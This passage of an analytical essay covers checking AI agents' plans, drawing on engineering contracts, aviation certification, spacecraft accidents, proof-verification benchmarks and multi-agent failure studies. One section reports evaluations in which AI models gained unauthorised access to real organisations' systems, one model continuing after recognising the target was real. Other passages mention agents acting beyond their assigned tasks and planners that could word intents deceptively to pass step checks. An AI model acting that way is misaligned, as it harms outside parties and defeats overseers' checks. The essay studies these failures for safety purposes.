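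*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces this way of reasoning to a logic that describes each command in a program by what must be true before it and what will be true after it. That works well when commands run one after another. When several programs run at once, one can change shared data while another is using it, so computer scientists added conditions for how much interference an operation can tolerate and how much it may cause. Step 2 needs a condition for the interference it can tolerate, because patients don't wait for the agent to finish. The slow program that relied on an out-of-date check in Amazon's October 2025 outage needed one too.

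Contracts also help settle who is responsible when car and aircraft makers assemble parts from many suppliers, which is the case Benveniste and colleagues have in mind. Designers routinely make hidden assumptions about other people's parts, and nobody can check those assumptions against the parts while they stay hidden. Once both sides have written contracts, each supplier can work independently, and the finished parts should fit together.

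If a contract is read as a bare implication, a false assumption does not break it, because the contract only covers what the component does when its assumptions hold. Contract-based design is stricter and counts an unmet assumption as an error in the overall design. The stricter reading is the useful one for plans, because under the looser one a clinic can lose its bookings even though step 5 met its contract.

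### Rushby's modular certification

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft as a whole. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, asked whether they could approve some of its software one component at a time. Manufacturers were moving functions from separate computers onto shared ones, where the functions could interact more, and wanted to reuse safety arguments from one aircraft to the next.

Rushby's example is an engine controller and the controller for a thrust reverser. Because the two interact, engineers can't safely analyse either one alone, so they would analyse each using assumptions about the other. Rushby warns that this reasoning is circular and can be unsound. Two campers might each promise to bring their half of the equipment if the other does, and both would keep their word if neither brought anything. The computer scientist K. L. McMillan published a rule in 1999 that avoids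 this problem, and Rushby verified it with a computer.

The larger problem is showing that nothing will go badly wrong when some parts have already failed. Regulators need this assurance as well as ordinary verification, which shows that things work correctly. The analysis of the thrust reverser must therefore include assumptions about how a broken engine controller behaves. Rushby sets out three requirements.

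*Partitioning* prevents a failed component from interfering with the memory, equipment or communications of the others. Something outside the components has to enforce this, because a failed component may not respect its limits. *Compositional Certification*, a later set of slides by Rushby, says that partitioning makes it safe to reason about components separately. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a restriction that the operating system enforces, such as denying the copying step permission to delete.

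*Separate guarantees for normal and abnormal conditions* specify what a component must still do when something has failed. In the clinic's plan, step 2 might stop after copying 60% of the bookings. Its guarantee for abnormal conditions could be to leave the old server untouched and report the failure. Step 5 should then erase nothing until it has received confirmation that the copy is complete.

*Controlled failure* means that a fault in one component must not cause a worse fault in the next. Rushby suggests ranking faults by severity and showing that each component never passes on a fault more severe than the worst it receives.

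He presented these ideas as a proposal that still needed mathematical development and a practical trial. Evidence of how well contracts work in practice is also limited. Benveniste and colleagues report that industrial partners in a European project praised contracts for improving their requirements, but praise from participants is weaker evidence than a comparison with projects that didn't use them. Writing contracts can also take considerable work. When Benveniste and colleagues wrote them for a simple parking garage, they found that even this was far too complex to handle without a software tool.

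The need has probably grown since Rushby's proposal. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, identifies increasing interaction and integration among aircraft systems as the main source of new certification problems.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A contract protects against a broken assumption only if someone has written that assumption down. Suppose the clinic's receptionists also take bookings by telephone and type them straight into the old server. Neither closing the website nor connecting it to the new server stops them from doing this, so the corrected plan still loses bookings.

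A very careful reader of the contracts might notice that step 1 guarantees only that the website accepts no bookings, while step 2 assumes that no bookings arrive at all. A reviewer who treats the two phrases as equivalent will approve the plan. Step 2's assumption follows from step 1's guarantee only if every booking comes through the website, a condition that is part of W in the notation of the world and the machine. If the agent has to write that condition down, a receptionist can immediately point out that it's false.

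Rushby uses Concorde's tyres to show why contracts can't cover every danger. Engineers had defined how the tyres carry the aircraft's weight on the runway and how their heat spreads into the space where the wheels retract. But they had defined no interface between the tyres and the fuel tanks in the wings, which pieces of a bursting tyre could pierce. This danger might not exist on an aircraft with a different layout, so the only way to find it is to examine the tyres on that particular aircraft. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form was infeasible, and limited his proposal to software components that share computers.

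Hazard analysis starts from a loss, so it doesn't depend on a list of interfaces. For the clinic, the loss is a patient who arrives to find no record of the appointment. Analysts would look for every way a booking could be missing from the new server. That would lead them to ask where bookings come from, which the receptionists can answer.

A system can also go wrong when everyone's assumptions about their neighbours are true. A reader's comment on Drexler's post *The open agency model* gives the examples of misaligned corporations made up of good people and the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each add a reasonable number of animals and together ruin the pasture. Contracts between the herders wouldn't help unless somebody had also set a limit for the whole pasture.

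One ambitious response is to build a model of the world that plans can be checked against. AI Objectives Institute's *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* describes a related design that would require wide-ranging formal modelling to produce a comprehensive world model. Its developers plan to begin with smaller applications in particular fields. Such a model could supply many assumptions that a planner would forget to state, but the people building it would have to know about details such as the receptionists or the tyres.

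### Sorting the accidents

The table below assigns each case to the least demanding check that would probably have exposed it. From least to most demanding, the checks are the step check, contracts, and hazard analysis of the whole system. Each entry assumes that a competent reviewer applied the check to the real program or command and had access to what people on the project knew.

| Case | Check | What the reviewer would have compared or asked |
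|---|---|---|
| Titan and Milstar | Step check | The constant on the rocket with the one the designers specified |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Step check | The unit in the file with the unit in the interface specification |
| Therac-25, Yakima | Step check | Whether the program checks the turntable on every pass |
| Lutz: programs that broke a written requirement | Step check | The program with the requirement, correctly read |
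| Therac-25, Tyler | Contracts | Whether the operator can change an entry while the magnets are moving |
| Patriot at Dhahran | Contracts | The running time the designers assumed with the Army's use |
| Ariane 5 | Contracts | The largest velocity the software could store with the new trajectory |
| SOHO | Contracts | What controllers must turn on after stopping the gyroscope |
| Mars Polar Lander | Contracts | What the software took a leg signal to mean with what the sensor engineers knew |
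| Starliner's timer | Contracts | When the rocket sets its clock with when the capsule reads it |
| ispace's 2023 lander | Contracts | The largest change in altitude the software would believe with the terrain on the new route |
| CrowdStrike | Contracts | The 21 values one part expected with the 20 it received |
| Lutz: interface faults and wrong limits | Contracts | The programmers' beliefs with those of the hardware engineers |
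| Lutz: missing checks on incoming data | Contracts, including abnormal conditions | What the software does when a sensor is broken |
| Warsaw | Hazard analysis | When could an aircraft on the runway be unable to brake? |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Hazard analysis | What would the aircraft and crew do after a false sensor reading? |
| Lutz: requirements nobody identified | Hazard analysis | What else could lead to this loss? |
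| Lutz and Mikulski: the debris cloud and the double failure in flight | Probably none | |

Some of these placements are debatable. Mars Climate Orbiter belongs under the step check only if the stated intent repeats the required unit. If the intent were just "record the size of each thruster firing", the faulty program would have passed. The placements of Ariane 5 and ispace are right only if somebody would have written down the relevant limit. Otherwise, both belong under hazard analysis.

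Johnson and Holloway's objection about hindsight applies to the whole right-hand column, because the questions are easy to choose after the accidents. It applies least to the step checks, where the correct value or behaviour was already clear and a reviewer only had to compare it with the program. It applies most to the 737 MAX and Warsaw, although a failed sensor and a landing on one wheel are not especially unusual events.

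More cases fall under contracts than under any other check. These are mostly well-known accidents, so the count is weak evidence of how often each kind of fault occurs. In most of them, one group had a fact that another group needed but lacked. A step check would have approved those designs, because the reviewer would have looked at one group's work at a time.

Someone also has to enforce a contract. Mars Climate Orbiter's written interface specification was in effect a contract, but it didn't prevent the loss of the spacecraft.

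### When the planner misunderstands the task

The check compares a step's action with its stated intent, so it can find a mistake only if the two disagree. If the same planner writes both, a misunderstanding will usually appear in both.

Suppose the clinic asks its agent to remove the test accounts from the booking system. The agent notices that some account names begin with T and assumes these are the test accounts, but the clinic uses T for temporary patients. The agent's action is to delete every account whose name begins with T, and its stated intent is to remove the test accounts, whose names begin with T. The step passes the check because the intent contains the same mistake as the action, and the clinic loses its temporary patients' records. The hand calculation that failed to expose Mars Climate Orbiter's units error had the same weakness.

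The number of flaws a step check catches depends on who writes the intents. In an invented example, a plan of 100 steps contains four in which the action departs from what the planner meant, and six in which the planner misunderstood the task. If the planner writes the intents, a perfect check finds the first four and none of the other six. If a second person writes them from the clinic's original request, and shares the planner's misunderstanding half the time, the check also finds three of the six. If the second person always shares it, the check finds only the first four.

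Drexler rightly asks for diverse and independent evaluators. But using separate systems to plan and evaluate doesn't make their mistakes independent. Developers could use copies of one model for both, and even different models could misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Drexler's suggestion that evaluators reject poorly explained plans won't help much here either, because a planner can explain a mistaken belief clearly.

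Deliberate deception is even harder to catch, because a planner could word each intent to match its action and split a harmful plan into steps that look harmless separately.

Contracts can make the shared misunderstanding visible, though they don't remove it. The agent's contract for the deletion would have to include the assumption that accounts beginning with T are test accounts. A receptionist at the clinic could reject that assumption in a few seconds, while a reviewer who knows only the plan can't tell whether it is true.

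## Evidence from AI systems that plan and act, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested step-by-step checking more thoroughly on mathematical proofs than on agents' plans. Proofs are also easier to check, so a reviewer that misses errors in proofs will probably miss more in plans.

### Step checks in mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. It compared reward models, which score another model's solutions so that developers can pick the best of many attempts. Some learned from a label on each step (process supervision) and others from one label on the whole solution (outcome supervision). They all trained on the same problems and solutions, so only the labels differed. Process supervision did better at every amount of data tested. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the experiment's main result as 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition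 math problems.

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and a label based on the final answer still counts it as correct. Lightman and colleagues thought the MATH dataset exaggerated this weakness, so they also had a large reward model judge whole solutions. This made outcome supervision more effective, but process supervision still performed better.

That experiment showed that step labels are useful for training, but it didn't measure how many wrong steps a reviewer misses. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this using 200 solutions by leading AI models to recent olympiad problems. Human experts graded all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. The researchers then tested 29 AI verifiers, scoring each by the average of its accuracy on right items and its accuracy on wrong items, so a verifier that approves everything gets 50%.

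GPT-5 was the best verifier, scoring 86.5% at judging single steps and 89.7% at judging whole solutions, but 70.6% at finding the first wrong step. Weaker verifiers approved nearly every step. One specialised reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on an older test of the same task.

A system can also get a high share of steps right and still produce few correct solutions. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The graders failed any step that relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was valid. A reviewer who checked each step in isolation would have passed many of those steps.

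*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs in university mathematics. Experts read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the fatal one.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
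| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

The last column matters to anyone repairing the proof, because if a verifier correctly rejects it for the wrong reason, they will look for the error in the wrong place. These rates are lower than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the proofs that a verifier judged easily. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than three-fifths of the invalid proofs in this set.

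Models do much better when a proof states more of its reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, distinguished correct equational proofs from broken ones 99% of the time. Its score fell to 74% at the next, more detailed level of checking.

The wording of a request also affects whether a model finds errors. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small models missed errors more often than frontier models by about 13 percentage points, but an automated search found prompts that helped a small model find errors it had missed. The search could keep trying prompts until one worked because it used proofs already known to be wrong, whereas a reviewer of a new proof doesn't know in advance whether it contains an error.

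### A proof with contracts

The most relevant result for plans comes from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), in which a model rewrote each proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A verifier then checked one module at a time, using the premises and conclusions of the modules it depended on. These premises and conclusions work much like contracts between software components.

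In one example, the verifier caught a flaw in a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier lemma showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. This is an interface flaw inside a proof, because the later lemma relied on more than the earlier one had shown.

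On the *Hard2Verify* problems, the method found around 90% of the errors, about as many as a model that read the original proof in one go, and raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage was larger on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected, and on these the method also found clearly more errors than the model that read each proof in one go.

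The rewriting is a weak point because the model can change the argument, in which case the verifier checks a different proof. Barkallah and colleagues added an optional comparison with the original to reduce this risk. They also ran the whole procedure up to eight times and accepted a proof only if every run accepted it. If each run had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all eight would miss it 0.4% of the time. Repeating the procedure would not help if every run made the same mistake in interpreting the proof.

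Process supervision is hard to apply to actions. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, but no comparable program can check whether an agent should delete a folder. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in agent settings the correctness of a single action "is not clear-cut" and that developers have to estimate it from what eventually happens. Step labels estimated this way still depend on outcomes, which process supervision was supposed to avoid.

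### What "specification" means in the agent data

The largest count of agent failures at first appears to support Lutz. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did during a task. The traces come from seven frameworks, software packages in which several language models work together. They studied 150 traces closely and derived 14 kinds of failure in three categories, a scheme they call MAST.

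In the latest version, system design issues account for about 44% of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents for 32% and task verification for 24%. *LumiMAS* (2025) calls the first category "Specification Issues", its name in an earlier version. HSE also gave 44% as the share for inadequate specification in British control systems, but the match is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other.

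HSE and MAST measure different things. HSE counted incidents in which the specification was wrong or incomplete, whereas MAST's first category includes agents that disobeyed a clearly specified task. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises that category as violations of task or role specifications, or missing conditions for stopping. The individual kinds of failure are more informative than the categories, so the table shows six of the 14, with the nearest term from the engineering studies in the last column.

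| Kind of failure | MAST category | Share | Nearest engineering term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | System design | 16% | A fault in execution |
| Acting differently from the stated reasoning | Between agents | 13% | A departure from stated intent |
| Not recognising when to stop | System design | 12% | Unclear: a missing requirement or a failure to follow one |
| Disobeying the task | System design | 12% | A departure from the specification |
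| Not asking for clarification | Between agents | 7% | A misunderstood requirement |
| Withholding information from another agent | Between agents | 1% | An interface flaw |

Of the 44%, only the 12% attributed to agents not recognising when to stop could plausibly come from missing requirements, and even then an agent may have missed a stopping condition that was in its instructions. Most of the category is closer to a coding fault, so it does not show that AI failures come from bad requirements, despite its old label.

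A step check tests for the kind of mismatch in the second row. It would also catch some of the disobedience if the stated intent repeated the user's instruction. Together these two kinds of failure make up about a quarter of those recorded, so step checks may have more to catch in agents than they would have had on Voyager and Galileo. Language models contradict their own plans in what they do more often than one would expect of compiled software.

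The count isn't a test of Lutz's main finding, though, because Cemri and colleagues defined a failure as not achieving the intended task and didn't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. The traces also come from models available by 2025, and newer models may repeat themselves less but misunderstand people just as often.

The labels may also be unreliable. Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). But 15 traces is a small sample, and a language model labelled the full collection. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they have the same inputs and definitions.

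People also disagree when they judge these failures. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged failed attempts by groups of agents to solve puzzles. The experts' kappa was only 0.398 on whether the agents had grounded their exchange in established facts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts looked for the single decisive error in each failed run. They marked the cases they were unsure of and discussed them until they all agreed. The discussion produces one answer per run, but several errors may have been necessary for the failure, as they were in the Cali crash.

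### Beliefs that agents didn't check

Studies that describe failures in more detail come closer to what Lutz found. *The Collaboration Tax* sorts its descriptions of failures into 16 themes, several of which involve unchecked beliefs or missing information. In 109 descriptions, agents moved something without confirming the layout. In 78 they gave a partner incomplete information, and in 64 they stated wrong counts that nobody had confirmed. The exact numbers are doubtful because agreement between the experts was low, but these failures resemble that of the program with the uncalibrated heater sensor more than a typing error.

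*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports similar behaviour by single agents in 900 traces. Agents guessed how a database was organised instead of checking. When something they needed was missing, they substituted a plausible alternative. In both cases the agent acted on a domain assumption it could have tested. The study also found malformed commands and endless loops, which are execution faults. In other cases, irrelevant data led agents to wrong conclusions.

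A step check would reject a malformed command but would probably approve a query built on a guessed database layout. The query matches the stated intent, such as retrieving last month's orders, and the reviewer knows no more about the layout than the agent does.

Most of the systems Cemri and colleagues studied let the agents share a workspace. When agents belong to different people, each has private information, as the hardware and software teams on a spacecraft did. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate list of failures for this situation. The list includes scope distortion, where the task changes as one agent passes it to another, and delegation without integration, where an agent hands out work but doesn't use the result. Agents also accept a claim because another agent repeated it, although neither has checked it.

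Some of the failures in MAST, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, have no counterpart on the new list because they require a shared process. The mix of causes therefore depends partly on how developers connect the agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which agents estimated probabilities in a fixed sequence. The later agents assumed that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence and committed to a confident figure without checking.

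These cases are as hard to classify by a single cause as industrial incidents were. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes often interact. Percentages from this or any similar scheme can't be compared with those from a count that allows only one label per failure.

### The evaluations that were connected to the internet

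Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the clearest case of a false domain assumption in an AI system. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

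In the tests, a model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment.

| | What Anthropic told the models | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | They were a simulation | Real systems were within reach |
| The internet | The models had no access | The machines had live access |
| Where to look for the information | Nothing | Only the fictional systems were in scope |

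Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed it until the review. Lutz had traced most interface faults on Voyager and Galileo to the same kind of miscommunication.

The exercise depended on the assumption that every system a model could reach was part of it. The models didn't need to be told which systems were off limits until that assumption failed, when the missing limit became a missing requirement. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

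A step check would have had trouble catching this, because a step whose stated intent was to search a machine for the secret information would have passed, since the action did that. Somebody could easily have checked the assumption itself by testing whether the machines could reach an outside address. Anthropic lists validating all internet access before a test among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

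The false assumption doesn't explain everything the models did, because each of them met evidence against it.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real website. In every run the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
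- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be wrong. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Its actions affected 15 real systems.
- An internal research model concluded late in its run that the system it had entered was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

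Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, where the harness is the software and settings around a model under test. That convincingly explains why the models could reach the real systems, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had the correct information and didn't act on it. A person reading the model's reasoning as it ran could have stopped those four runs, and Anthropic names real-time monitoring as another measure that would have helped.

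In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model got into a real organisation's systems. This rate doesn't show how often the assumption was false, because a false assumption can be harmless for thousands of runs until a model depends on it.

The account is also the developer's own. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Investigators of the spacecraft losses could assume that the engineers were trying to state their intent correctly, but an AI planner may not be trying to do so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident, describes agents that took part despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

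METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes in such cases. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators of the spacecraft losses could compare the code with requirements documents, but training a model produces no document that lists the goals the model learned.

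### STPA on AI systems

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to AI tools that help engineers carry out STPA. The controllers in this analysis are the language model, the software that validates its output, a component that combines several answers by voting, the gate that releases finished reports, and the engineer on call.

The analysis found hazards in the connections as well as in the model, and each became a safety constraint. For example, the tool could email a report while validation errors were unresolved, or attribute two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model without alerting anyone. The written principles that guide the model could change between runs. Someone could also steer the result by tampering with the description of the system under analysis.

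This shows that engineers can apply STPA to a system that includes a language model and get specific, usable constraints, but not that the hazards are common or that a competent reviewer without STPA would have missed them. An ordinary checklist, for example, might include a check for unresolved errors in an emailed report. A fair test would have two groups analyze the same system, one with STPA and one without, and compare what they found with what later went wrong.

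*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to do the analysis, arguing that they could handle the large volume of documents STPA produces and make the results more consistent. This could help, because the amount of work STPA takes is an obstacle to using it. But a model that hasn't been given the relevant test results, such as those for Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors, can't supply them any better than a person can.

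### Proofs about combining safe parts

Several papers from 2026 examine mathematically whether a system made up of safe agents must itself be safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small counterexample that it need not be. Suppose a forbidden capability c requires two others, a and b, at the same time. If one agent has only a and another has only b, neither can reach c alone, but together they can. For example, one agent might be able to read medical records and another to publish web pages, so together they could publish the records.

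The proof depends on capabilities that require a combination of earlier ones. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, any route to c would begin with something one of the agents already had. That agent could then reach c by itself, and testing each agent in isolation would be enough. An analyst who draws arrows only from one capability to another will therefore miss the danger, because no single arrow leads to c.

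*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can be drawn up so that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. For example, suppose agents A1 and A2 hold the first halves of two passwords, agents B1 and B2 hold the matching second halves, and only a complete password is dangerous. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so all four agents would have to be on the list, but A1 and B1 are dangerous together.

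1. A1 and B2 are safe together, because their halves don't match. Both must be on the list.
2. A2 and B1 are safe together for the same reason. Both must be on the list.
3. A1 and B1 are now both on the list, so they should be safe together. But their halves match, so they aren't.

The proof shows that no list can be both safe and complete for these agents. A more cautious list that approves only A1 and B2 would be safe, but it would forbid A2 and B1, which are harmless together. Developers could reasonably choose the safe list anyway.

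*Pandora's Toolbox* adds that most of its results about tasks split among several agents also apply to one agent doing all the pieces alone, which is close to carrying out the steps of a plan. A monitor that could read every agent's context would make the problem easier, but the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own safeguards.

These proofs are consistent with the assume-guarantee rule for contracts. They show that "safe alone" is the wrong thing to certify, because it leaves out what the agents pass to each other. If the first agent's contract guaranteed that medical records never leave it, and something enforced that guarantee, the second agent's ability to publish would do no harm. *Safety is Non-Compositional* claims that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee, but this holds only for checks that ignore the connections between components.

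The proofs also don't show how often real agents combine in this way. *AgentRFC* (2026) examines the protocols, or communication rules, that agents use to call tools and delegate work. It argues that a security property can hold for each protocol separately but fail when developers connect them, though its findings on this are preliminary. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the system. It bases this on earlier research, including MAST and work on accidents in which every component worked as designed, rather than on a new experiment.

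Developers can automate some interface checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* attaches a contract to each basic operation, derived from its type signature, which declares the kinds of data the operation accepts and returns. A computer can check these contracts without human labels, and the structural checks cover every case. Such a contract would have rejected CrowdStrike's list of 20 values if the declared type had required 21. It would have accepted Mars Climate Orbiter's file unless the declared type included the unit, and it cannot test whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet.
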